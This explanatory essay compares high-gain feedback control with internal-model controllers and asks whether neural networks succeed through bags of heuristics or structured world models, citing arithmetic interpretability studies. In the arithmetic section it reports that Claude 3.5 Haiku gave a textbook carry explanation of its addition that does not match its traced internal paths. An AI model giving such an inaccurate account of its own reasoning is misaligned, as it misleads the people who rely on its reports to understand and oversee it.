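# Large-capacity heuristics in neural networks compared with high-gain control

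## The question and the terms it needs

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a quantity, such as a temperature or a speed, close to a chosen value while outside influences push it away. A controller can do this by reacting very strongly to the error it measures, but a small error remains. It can also contain a component that reproduces the outside influence and cancels it, which can remove the error entirely.

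Neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI systems, seem to present a similar case. A network may do a task well because training has given it a huge number of shortcuts, each good for some of the inputs, or because it has learned a compact account of how the subject matter works. The comparison with control treats the network's capacity for shortcuts as the counterpart of how strongly a controller reacts. This comparison is a hypothesis, and parts of it may well be wrong.

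### Two controllers for one room

An electric heater and a thermometer are used to keep a room at 20 °C. It is cold outside, especially at night, so the room loses heat at a rate that varies from 0.5 kilowatts in the afternoon to 1.5 kilowatts before dawn. The weather is the *disturbance*, an outside influence that pushes the controlled quantity away from its target. The *error* is the gap between the target and the measured value. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, writes it as e = r − y, where r is the target and y is the output. If the people in the room are content with any temperature between 19 and 21 °C, the *tolerance*, the largest error that still counts as success, is 1 °C.

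A high-gain controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the error. The *gain* is the factor by which it multiplies the error. With a gain of 2 kilowatts per degree, a room half a degree too cold gets 1 kilowatt. The defect of this design is that it heats only when there is an error. Before dawn, when the heater has to supply 1.5 kilowatts, the room sits about three quarters of a degree below target. In the afternoon it sits about a quarter of a degree below. Both errors are within the tolerance, and a higher gain would shrink them, though never to zero. No part of this controller corresponds to the weather or the time of day.

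Bechhoefer's tutorial shows that higher gain makes the output noisier, because the loop responds to a flicker in the thermometer reading exactly as it does to a real change of temperature. High gain also cannot overcome *saturation*, the limit beyond which an actuator (here the heater) cannot push harder, whatever signal it receives. If the heater can deliver at most 3 kilowatts and the room loses 4 on an exceptionally cold night, the room gets colder at any gain, and a more sophisticated controller could not prevent it.

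The controller could instead contain two extra parts, an integrator and an oscillator. The integrator adds up past errors and settles at the constant output the room needs, here 1 kilowatt. The oscillator produces a 24-hour wave, and the error adjusts the wave's size and timing until it adds half a kilowatt before dawn and subtracts half a kilowatt in the afternoon. If the weather follows a steady daily wave, the error then goes to zero, and the heater's output keeps rising and falling without it. The integrator and the oscillator are *internal models*, which in control theory are parts of a controller that can themselves generate the disturbance, or the reference signal if the target moves. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two devices as its basic examples, with an integrator for constant signals and an oscillator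 for waves of known frequency but unknown size and timing.

We cannot tell the controllers apart by checking only whether the room is within a degree of 20, but we can by disconnecting the thermometer and feeding each controller a false reading of exactly 20 degrees. The high-gain controller then switches the heater off and leaves it off, while the controller with the oscillator continues its daily cycle. Bin and colleagues define an output-driven internal model in much the same way, as a subsystem that can still produce the outside signals while the output sits at its target value.

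### The internal model principle

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces the contrast between these designs to the theory of linear feedback, which research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories had firmly established by the 1930s. Error feedback alone can reduce the final error only if the gain is high. Feedback with an internal model brings the error to exactly zero at moderate gain, even if the controlled system differs somewhat from what the designer assumed. This requires a more complicated controller, with parts specific to the signals it has to handle. The oscillator in the room, for example, is made for a daily cycle and does not help when guests leave the front door open at random.

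An internal model is enough for perfect regulation, which is useful to an engineer. More surprisingly, work in the mid-1970s showed that, under certain conditions, an internal model is also necessary. That work included *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976). Informally, the principle is that if a controller achieves perfect regulation, and continues to achieve it when the plant changes, then it uses feedback of the error and contains a model of the outside signal. The *plant* is whatever the controller acts on, here the room and its heater.

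The principle fails without the requirement that regulation survive changes in the plant. Bin and colleagues point out that a system whose output stays at the target whatever the input would otherwise count as a perfect regulator, even though it contains no model. A perfectly insulated room is one example. The requirement rules it out because regulation would fail if the insulation cracked.

The word "perfect" matters more for the comparison with networks. In *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, Isidori and Marconi (2008) order control problems by how much information about the disturbance is available to the controller. In the easiest case, which they regard as unrealistic, the controller receives the disturbance itself in real time. At the other extreme, nothing is known about the disturbance, and the best one can hope for is a guaranteed bound on the error.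 In the intermediate case, the disturbance belongs to a known family, such as all the solutions of one differential equation. Internal models are useful in this case, and zero error becomes a sensible goal.

A bounded error is a recognised aim in control, and the exact internal model principle does not apply to it. A tolerance of 1 degree therefore leaves room for designs with no internal model. Lack of knowledge is not the only reason to accept a bounded error. Bin and colleagues call zero error an "often quite idealistic" requirement, and they report a proof that no finite-dimensional controller can guarantee it for nonlinear systems open to unstructured perturbations. According to the forum post *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, the error in many control systems becomes small but never quite reaches zero. An approximate version of the principle addresses the separate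 question of whether a small error requires an approximate model.

It is also unclear how much the word "model" means here. Another explanatory post, *The Internal Model Principle*, says that "every word needs a footnote" in the usual one-line summary of the result. An integrator counts as a model of constant signals, though few people would say that it represents the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is far too permissive and covers systems that do not use an internal model. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* illustrates a related complaint with two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. While both keep correct time, the state of either gives the state of the other, so by the principle's standard each models the other. But breaking the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth,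 because the two are correlated without being causally linked.

The principle requires a model only under strict conditions, and that model may be much simpler than what people have in mind when they ask whether an AI system understands its world.

### The same question about a neural network

A neural network takes an input written as numbers, such as a sentence, an image or a board position, and turns it into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and a large network has billions of them. *Training* sets their values through an automatic procedure that runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, whereas in the room the error signal arrives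 continuously while the controller is working.

*Capacity* is how much a network can store or represent, and it can be measured in parameters or bits. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each occupies two gigabytes, which limits how much it can hold. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that space training fills with usable information.

A network can use its capacity in more than one way. A network that forecasts the height of the tide in a harbour from the date and hour could *memorize*, storing the recorded height for each hour in its training data. It would then give perfect answers for those hours and nothing useful for the rest. It could instead store *heuristics*, simple rules that give useful answers on part of the input space, such as "high water comes about fifty minutes later than yesterday" or "tides are larger around new and full moon". A *bag of heuristics*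 is a collection of many such rules whose outputs are combined, with no single general algorithm. Or the network could hold a structured model, in which a few quantities such as the positions of the moon and the sun, together with the response of the harbour basin, determine every answer.

A big enough bag of heuristics might forecast the tide to within ten centimetres, which may be all a harbour master needs. Failures are more likely when the inputs change. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. If the port moves its gauge to another harbour, rules that implicitly depended on the old basin give wrong heights, whereas a structured model needs a correction only in the part that describes the basin. An *adversarial input* is a harsher test because someone has chosen it to make the network fail. An adversary searches for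 errors that might be rare enough to ignore if they occurred only at random.

Finite capacity limits pure memorization. Alfred Harwood, writing online about the structure of agents, notes that a large language model can receive more possible sentences than it has room to list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. A finite lookup table must therefore differ somewhere from a program that computes the intended function, though perhaps only on inputs that nobody will ever type. The counting argument is also much weaker against a bag of heuristics than against a table, because one heuristic covers many inputs.

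### Three tests for a world model

In a trained network or agent, a *world model* is information about the states of an environment and how they change. Researchers test for world models in different ways, and a network can pass one test and fail another.

The behavioural test uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The experimenter checks whether the outputs could all have come from one consistent world. Two histories that leave the world in the same state should lead to the same predictions afterwards, and histories that leave it in different states should eventually lead to different ones. A finite set of checks, scored with some tolerance, can still miss an inconsistency.

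The decoding test examines a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an input. An experimenter trains a second, usually much smaller, program called a probe to read some fact about the world from those numbers, such as the position of the moon in the tide example. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, much as the clock in Aberystwyth carries information about Brighton that plays no part in what happens there.

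The use test adds an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations to encode a different state of the world, then checks whether the output changes as the new state would require. For example, if changing the moon's encoded position shifts the forecast tide by the right amount, the network relies on that information. This is the most demanding of the tests, but it supports conclusions only about the interventions tried.

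Even the use test can mislead if it covers only one moment. In the high-gain controller, the error signal is a fair guide to the weather, because multiplying it by the gain gives the heat that the room is losing. A probe would decode this easily, and tampering with the signal would change the heater's output just as colder weather would. But the controller has no internal model, because it lacks the information about how the state changes that the second half of the definition requires. The false thermometer reading exposes this lack. A convincing test of a network has to check for the rules by which its encoded world moves from one state to the next, as well as for the states.

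### Two claims to test

There appears to be no literature comparing capacity with gain, so the comparison has to draw on control theory and on studies of how trained networks arrive at their answers. Wonham leaves adaptation and learning as open issues for the internal model principle. The closest work on neural networks may be Beebe's thesis, *Knowledge Transfer in Cognitive Systems Theory*, which places many popular networks in the cybernetic tradition as "error-controlled regulators". But Beebe regards those networks as model-based, with effective models learned through feedback, which counts against the idea that capacity could replace a model.

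That idea, the sufficiency claim, is the first of two claims that are easy to confuse. It holds that capacity is enough for competence within a tolerance, without a structured model. A network that performs well and turns out on inspection to be a bag of heuristics would support the claim. Finding that good performance regularly goes with a model that passes the use test would weaken it. The post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a result in the theory of agents that its author hopes to see proved, and which points in that second direction: a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the model's size or its optimization power grows. Extra size would then make a world model more likely, whereas on the sufficiency claim it makes one less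 necessary. Both can be true, since a larger network has room for a model as well as for more shortcuts. Which of them training tends to produce is an empirical question.

The necessity claim is the stronger one. It holds that distribution shift, adversaries and finite capacity force a network to learn a structured model if it is to reach a higher level of competence. These pressures play the same role as noise and saturation in high-gain control. When a heuristic network fails under shift, the failure shows that its shortcuts were inadequate, but not whether further training would replace them with a model, add shortcuts for the new cases, or leave the problem unfixed. Such failures therefore shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the necessity claim. When high gain is not good enough in a control system, an engineer notices the problem and adds an oscillator. A network has only its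 training to make the corresponding change, so the necessity claim depends on whether training makes it.

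## A control loop held within tolerance by gain alone

How far gain can go without a model is a question with exact answers for a loop even simpler than the heated room. Let x measure how far some quantity lies above its target, so that the size of x is the error, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x + u + d.

Here d is the disturbance, u is the corrective action and time is in seconds. Without correction, x drifts towards d and covers nearly two thirds of the distance in the first second. Let d be constant at 1. The sensor reads x + n, where n is noise, and the high-gain controller sets u = −k(x + n), where k is the gain.

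With a perfect sensor the loop reduces to dx/dt = −(1 + k)x + 1, and x settles at 1/(1 + k). A gain of 9 leaves an error of 0.1, and a gain of 99 leaves 0.01. A large enough gain meets any tolerance above zero. Ilchmann and Ryan use the term λ-tracking for the aim of eventually keeping the error no larger than λ, where λ is any value above zero that the designer chooses.

A proportional-plus-integral controller adds an integrator, like the one in the heated room, to the proportional correction. This loop can come to rest only at x = 0, where the integral term alone supplies the −1 that cancels d.

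### Noise and the best gain

Now suppose the sensor's reading includes white noise n, a random signal equally strong at every frequency, with intensity 0.001. The sensor is fairly good, since averaging its reading over one second leaves a typical error of about 0.03.

The noise enters the loop multiplied by k, and the loop smooths it over roughly 1/(1 + k) seconds. Raising the gain therefore lets in more noise and also averages it over a shorter stretch. The variance that this produces in x is 0.001k²/(2(1 + k)), which for large k grows in proportion to k. Adding the square of the steady error gives a mean squared error of

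1/(1 + k)² + 0.001k²/(2(1 + k)).

The first term falls as k rises, and the second grows. Their sum is smallest where (1 + k)³ − (1 + k) = 4000, near k = 15, and the root mean square error there is about 0.105. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 cut the error tenfold with the perfect sensor, but with this sensor it raises the error from 0.12 to 0.22.

Whether gain alone is enough depends heavily on the tolerance. Any gain between 5 and 80 keeps the root mean square error within 0.2, but no gain keeps it within 0.1. A better sensor helps less than one might expect, because the smallest achievable error is roughly proportional to the cube root of the noise intensity. Making that error ten times smaller requires a sensor with about a thousandth of the noise.

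A proportional-plus-integral controller with gains of 1 and 0.25 has an error of about 0.018 with the original sensor. All of that error comes from noise, because the integrator brings the steady error to zero. The controller therefore doesn't need high gain, and at low gain little noise gets in.

The integral loop corrects disturbances more slowly than the loop with k = 15. The k = 15 loop responds in about 0.06 seconds, and if the disturbance switches on suddenly, the error, leaving noise aside, never exceeds 0.063. In the integral loop, the same disturbance drives the error up to 0.44 after 1.5 seconds, and the error takes about 13 seconds to fall back below 0.1. Lower gains would reduce the noise further, without limit, but would also lengthen the recovery. The integral loop is therefore the more accurate choice only if larger errors are tolerable for about 15 seconds after every change.

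### A model of the wrong disturbance

If the disturbance is a wave, d = sin t, with a period of about six seconds, instead of a constant, the loop with k = 15 works almost as before and leaves an error of amplitude 0.06. The integral loop leaves 0.47, not much better than the 0.71 that would remain with no controller. Its integrator slightly increases the error here, since its proportional gain of 1 alone would leave 0.45.

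The right model for the disturbance sin t is an oscillator with the same frequency. One version has internal quantities p and q that follow dp/dt = −q + 0.5(x + n) and dq/dt = p, and the controller applies u = −(x + n) − p. If x and n are zero, p and q oscillate indefinitely at frequency 1. This controller removes sin t completely, leaving only the noise. But it leaves an error of 0.5 against the constant disturbance, because the oscillator contributes nothing in that case.

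| Controller | Error with d = 1 | Error with d = sin t | Longest delay before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 15 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.11 s |
| Gain of 1 with integrator | 0.018 | 0.33 | 4.4 s |
| Gain of 1 with oscillator | 0.50 | 0.019 | 1.1 s |

The errors in the table are root mean square values with noise included. Each model is five or six times better than gain on the signal it was built for, but several times worse than gain on the other model's signal. If the disturbance runs only 1.5% faster than the oscillator, the oscillator loses its advantage and leaves the same amplitude as a gain of 15. At 10% faster, it leaves 0.40. These figures are for one tuning, and a designer unsure of the disturbance could add an integrator or an oscillator to a high gain. But that design would still rely on gain to reduce the error whenever the model was wrong, and the high gain would bring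 back the noise.

Gain and model seem less opposed in these results if we describe each controller as engineers do, by its gain at each frequency. This is the size of the swings in its output divided by the size of the swings in its input. Multiplying it by the plant's response gives the *loop gain*, and the error is small where the loop gain is high. The first controller in the table has a gain of 15 at every frequency. The integral controller's gain is 1.03 at the frequency of sin t and rises without limit as the frequency goes to zero. This controller beats a flat gain of 15 only on disturbances slower than about one cycle every seven minutes. The oscillator's gain is infinite at frequency 1 and modest elsewhere.

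An internal model gives the loop infinite gain at the disturbance's frequency. Sensor noise at that frequency also passes into x undiminished, but it is a negligible share of the total noise. High gain at all frequencies suppresses every disturbance moderately well but lets in noise across the whole range. To do better, the designer has to know the disturbance's frequency.

### Delay and saturation

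Suppose the reading reaches the controller 0.05 seconds late. The controller then corrects an error that may already have changed. This makes little difference for slow changes, but at some frequency the delay and the plant's slow response together shift the correction by half a cycle, so it adds to the error it should remove. If the loop gain at that frequency is 1 or more, any small oscillation grows.

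For this loop the critical frequency ω satisfies arctan ω + 0.05ω = π, which gives about 32 radians per second, or five cycles per second. The loop gain reaches 1 at that frequency when k = √(1 + ω²), also about 32, and the loop is unstable for any larger k. At k = 32 the steady error is 0.03, so gain alone can no longer meet the tolerance of 0.01 that a gain of 99 met earlier, even with a perfect sensor. A controller that works at low gain tolerates a much longer delay. The integral loop stays stable with a delay of more than four seconds.

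Saturation hurts both designs. On the exceptionally cold night, the actuator is too weak to cancel the disturbance, but even a less severe limit slows the high-gain loop. Starting from an error of 1, a gain of 15 requires an effort of 15. If the actuator can supply only 2, the error takes 0.57 seconds to fall to 0.13, instead of the 0.16 seconds calculated for a much stronger actuator.

The integrator also has a problem called *windup*. Suppose the actuator limit is still 2 and the disturbance jumps from 1 to 3 for ten seconds, then returns to 1. While the disturbance is at 3, the actuator is at its limit and the error stays near 1 in either design. The integrator keeps adding up this error, although the larger total can't increase the actuator's output. When the disturbance drops back, the accumulated total holds the actuator at its limit for another 3.5 seconds, and x swings to about −0.94.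 The error takes about 21 seconds in all to come back below 0.1. The loop with k = 15 takes 0.6 seconds because it has no accumulated total. The usual remedy is to stop the integrator while the actuator is at its limit, which works well but requires the controller to have information about the limit.

### The approximate internal model principle

Ignoring noise, the loop with k = 15 keeps the error from a constant disturbance within 0.063. A theorem seems to rule this out, because the loop contains nothing that could generate a constant.

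*Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) proves a version of the internal model principle: a system that detects a class of outside signals and regulates against them perfectly must contain a subsystem capable of generating them all. The proof assumes signal detection in place of the usual requirement that regulation survive changes in the plant, and it does not need the system to be divided into plant and controller. *An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) extends the result to imperfect regulation, motivated by biology, where a cell that adapts to a change in its surroundings may return only roughly to its previous level of activity.

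The theorem covers a family of systems, one for each value of a small number ε. Each system's state x changes at the rate f(x, ε) + d·g(x, ε), and its output is y = h(x, ε), where d is the outside signal and f, g and h are smooth functions of x and ε. The signal, which could be a constant or a steady wave, comes from a bounded source that keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting state.

- The *relative degree* r is the number of times one must differentiate the output before d appears in it. The system *detects* the signal if r exists and is the same for every ε.
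- The system *adapts approximately* if the output and its first r derivatives all end up within a bound proportional to ε. The output must therefore become slow as well as small.
- The system has an *approximate internal model* if it contains a subsystem, driven only by the output, that can generate every signal in the class to within an error proportional to ε while the output is itself that small.

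The theorem states that detection and approximate adaptation together imply an approximate internal model. Andrews and colleagues first show that for every signal d in the class, the whole system has a motion along which the output and its derivatives are small at all times. They then change coordinates so that the first r coordinates are the output and its derivatives, and z contains the rest. In these coordinates the r-th derivative of the output has the form b + a·d, where a and b depend on the state and detection guarantees that a is not zero. Since this derivative is nearly zero, d must be nearly −b/a. The output coordinates are also nearly zero, and a and b are smooth, so setting those coordinates and ε to zero changes −b/a by an amount of order ε. This leaves a function of z alone that approximately reproduces the signal, so z is the approximate internal model.

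The integral loop illustrates this if its integrator leaks slightly. Let the integral term z follow dz/dt = 0.25x − εz, and let u = −x − z. For d = 1, the error settles at 4ε/(1 + 8ε) instead of zero. The derivative of the output is −2x − z + d, so the recipe in the proof gives z as the estimate of d, and z settles at 1/(1 + 8ε). With ε = 0.01, the error is 0.037 and the estimate is 0.93. The error is small because the loop contains a slightly imperfect model of a constant.

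The paper's biological example has the same structure. In the bacterium *E. coli*, membrane receptors drive the motor that moves the cell. After a step in attractant concentration, chemical modification of the receptors returns their activity to its earlier level. If two of the reaction rates are equal, the return is perfect and the chemistry acts as an integrator. If they differ by ε, the return has an error of order ε and the integrator is approximate.

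The theorem does not apply to high gain. With ε = 1/(1 + k), the loop with a perfect sensor becomes dx/dt = −x/ε + d. It detects the signal, with r = 1 for every ε. The error for d = 1 is ε, and for d = sin t both the error and its derivative are at most about ε, so the loop also adapts approximately. But its only state is the output, so there is no remainder z to generate anything. The smoothness assumption fails because −x/ε is undefined at ε = 0. The proof replaces the small output by zero and assumes this changes b very little. Here b is −x/ε, and when x is about εd, b is about −d, which is as large as the signal. Measuring time in units of ε removes the division, but then the signal is multiplied by ε and the system no longer detects it at ε = 0.

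A control loop can therefore have small error without containing an approximate model. Small error does require such a model if the system stays well behaved as the error goes to zero, but a high-gain loop reduces its error through a parameter that grows without limit. This gives the sufficiency claim a precedent in control theory, although noise and delay limit it to moderate tolerances. The theorem also can't be applied to a single system in isolation, because a loop with an error of 0.06 could belong to either kind of family, and "proportional to ε" is meaningless for one value of ε. Applying the theorem requires knowing how the system would change if it became more accurate.

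### Accuracy from a larger model

Besides increasing the gain, a designer can meet a tighter tolerance by enlarging a generic internal model step by step. Such a model encodes very little about the disturbance.

Suppose the disturbance repeats with a known period but has an unknown shape. Any such signal is the sum of a constant and sine waves at the fundamental frequency and its multiples, the *harmonics*. The designer can include an integrator for the constant and oscillators for as many harmonics as seem worthwhile. Even a sinusoidal disturbance may need several oscillators, because nonlinearities in the plant can generate harmonics in the error, as *Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) points out. Each oscillator adds two states to the controller.

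*Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2021) proves two bounds on the error for one class of nonlinear plants. The peak error is at most a constant divided by the gain, and the root mean square error over a period is at most another constant divided by one more than the number of oscillators. The gain has to exceed a threshold to keep the loop stable, but the threshold does not rise with the number of oscillators, so a designer can fix the gain and keep adding oscillators.

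In a simulation with a deliberately awkward plant, a plain controller had a peak error of 1.26 at a gain of 2 and 0.12 at a gain of 40. At the gain of 2, an integrator reduced the peak error to 0.31, one oscillator to 0.09, two to 0.02 and four to almost zero. With sensor noise, the plain controller did best near a gain of 20, with a peak error of 0.62, and did worse at 40. The regulator with three oscillators reached 0.17. This comparison may slightly favor the internal-model regulator, because in the printed equations the noise enters every term of the plain controller but is missing from one term of the regulator.

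The results for a wrong period are more interesting for the comparison with networks. With oscillators 1% off the true frequency, the error stopped falling at 0.08 however many there were. At 5% off it stopped at 0.20, and at about 1.62 times the true frequency (the golden ratio) it stayed at 0.29, hardly better than with the integrator alone. All of these still beat the plain controller at the same gain, and in the noisy runs they beat it at every gain tried. The wrong oscillators do much better here than in the loop with sin t because the disturbance has a large constant part, which the integrator removes. Whether a partly wrong model does worse than gain alone depends on how much of the disturbance it gets right.

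Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, use a counting argument to show why no finite-dimensional controller can guarantee zero error. They take a plant almost as simple as the loop above, with a single sine wave as the disturbance, and allow a slight continuous distortion in how the wave acts on the plant. Even a tiny distortion can add small amounts of any finite set of harmonics. A smooth system with m states can generate all the small combinations of N harmonics and a constant only if m is at least 2N + 1. So for a controller of any finite size, some tiny distortion contains a wave that the controller cannot reproduce, and the error is not exactly zero. When the number of harmonics is limited, the regulator in *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation* (Marconi, Isidori and Praly, 2012) achieves zero error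 if its dimension exceeds a bound set by that number. Below the bound some error remains, though a design parameter can make it as small as desired.

Marconi and Praly (2006), in *Practical Output Regulation without High-Gain*, regard growing dimension as a drawback, like high gain. They describe earlier methods that approximate the required control signal by polynomials and reproduce it with a linear internal model, whose dimension tends to grow indefinitely as the allowed error shrinks. Their design achieves *practical regulation*, an error as small as the designer likes, without increasing the gain or the dimension. This is the main claim of the journal version, *Uniform Practical Nonlinear Output Regulation* (Marconi and Praly, 2008).

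This design meets a tighter tolerance with a larger lookup table instead. The internal model contains a filter with a fixed number of states, a little over twice the combined dimension of the plant and the source of the disturbance, and a function that converts the filter's state into the control action the plant needs at that moment. The function exists in theory but is very hard to calculate, so the conference paper approximates it with a table of grid points, each pairing a filter state with the right action. A smaller error requires a finer grid, and halving the spacing doubles the number of points along a line and multiplies it by eight in a three-dimensional region. The designer still needs the equations of the plant and of the disturbance to fill in the table.

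A regulator can also fit its internal model to data while it runs, as in Bin, Bernard and Marconi's (2020) *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*. The paper addresses a practical complaint that adding an internal model usually requires a higher gain, which makes cruder controllers preferable even though they are less accurate in the long run. The proposed design does not use a high-gain stabilizer, and its final error depends on how well the fitted model predicts. That error goes to zero if the models available for fitting include a correct one.

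## Arithmetic and Othello solved by many small rules

Engineers know whether a controller contains an oscillator because they designed it. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network, so researchers have to examine it to find out whether it uses many small rules or one general procedure. Arithmetic with small numbers and finding legal moves in the board game Othello suit this work because the right answer is always known.

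### Finding the arithmetic inside a language model

A *language model* is a network that continues text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or short numbers, and gives each possible next token a score, the *logit*, which is higher for more likely tokens. The models in this section are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers with two kinds of component. *Attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another. *Multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) work on one position at a time, and each contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron becomes active when its input contains some pattern, and then adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, which can raise the logits of particular tokens.

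In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. None had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations.

The main tool was *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaces one component's output with the output it gave for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component matters to the calculation. Repeating this for every component at every position identifies a *circuit*, the part of the network that does the task.

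In Llama3-8B, the first MLP adds numerical detail to each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers above 100. Attention heads then copy the two operands and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over all arithmetic prompts. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer.

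Most of the neurons in the later MLPs are also unnecessary for a given operation. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, are enough, which makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. The sets for different operations overlap only partly.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands and saw recognisable patterns. Some neurons are active when an operand or the result falls in a certain range, for example when the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, for example when an operand is even or leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Others respond to digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. A few neurons are active when both operands are equal, and in subtraction it makes sense for these to raise the logit of 0 because the result is 0. In division, some neurons promote a few unrelated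 results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

For "226 − 68 =", the range neuron slightly raises the logit of every number from 150 to 180, and other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers that include 158. 158 gets the largest total, so no single neuron has to determine the answer.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron counted as a match if its most activating prompts overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons and allowed many ranges and remainders, so the 91% figure is less impressive than it looks. They acknowledge that people chose the categories.

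The *ablation* experiments, which switch neurons off, are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Several other rules support the same answer, so accuracy on the covered prompts didn't fall to zero. In a second experiment, the neurons switched off for each prompt came from all the rules that apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

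The method makes mistakes. Llama3-8B gets 97% of the additions right but only 84% of the multiplications. Llama3-70B gets 99% of the multiplications right but only 73% of the divisions, compared with the smaller model's 92%. GPT-J gets just 23% of the additions right. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B to test whether the model fails where it has too few rules. The wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their rule should cover, and others raise the right answer's logit too little. The sample and the difference are both small, but the result doesn't support the idea that more rules would have prevented these errors.

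Public snapshots from Pythia-6.9B's training show when the rules appeared. They accumulated gradually between step 23,000, the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, and step 143,000, the last. At each stage, the rules that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. The snapshots showed no sign that the rules had displaced an earlier method or that the model switched to a general procedure late in training. This counts mildly against the necessity claim, because longer training refined the collection of rules without replacing it. But the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions right, so training may work differently in a model that is good at arithmetic.

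### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by combining "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get a number near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, using a stored entry for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a sum that ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

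Neither path has to be very good. The last digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 as the nearest candidates, so the approximate path only has to be within 5 of the truth, and 92 is close enough. The school method needs a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, but the model can skip it because the approximate path estimates the whole sum. When researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote the textbook explanation, that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This does not match the paths they traced.

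The last-digit path is a lookup table with 100 entries, whereas listing every sum of two numbers below 100 would take 10,000. Each entry is a narrow heuristic, but it can apply widely, including outside plain arithmetic. For example, the entry for 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal, because 36 ends in 6 and the year before the journal began, 1959, ends in 9. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

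### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account of addition that sounds much more like a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

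A line and one circle together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix too. On the circle with T = 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On this circle, 36 lies at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Their sum is 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at the point for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, where 95 lies.

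To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the experimenters ran it on one sum and inserted the representation of an operand from another. Inserting the full original activations raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix, which has only nine components, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Deleting the helix from the activations did about as much harm as deleting the operand's whole representation. After the attention heads bring the two numbers together, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits.

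The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model stores numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the T = 10 circle follows a last-digit rule, and one that responds to a stretch of the T = 100 circle follows something close to a range rule. Both accounts also require the same precision. Once the small circles have fixed the last digit, the large circle only has to separate sums that are 10 apart, so it can tolerate an error of up to 5, or 18 degrees.

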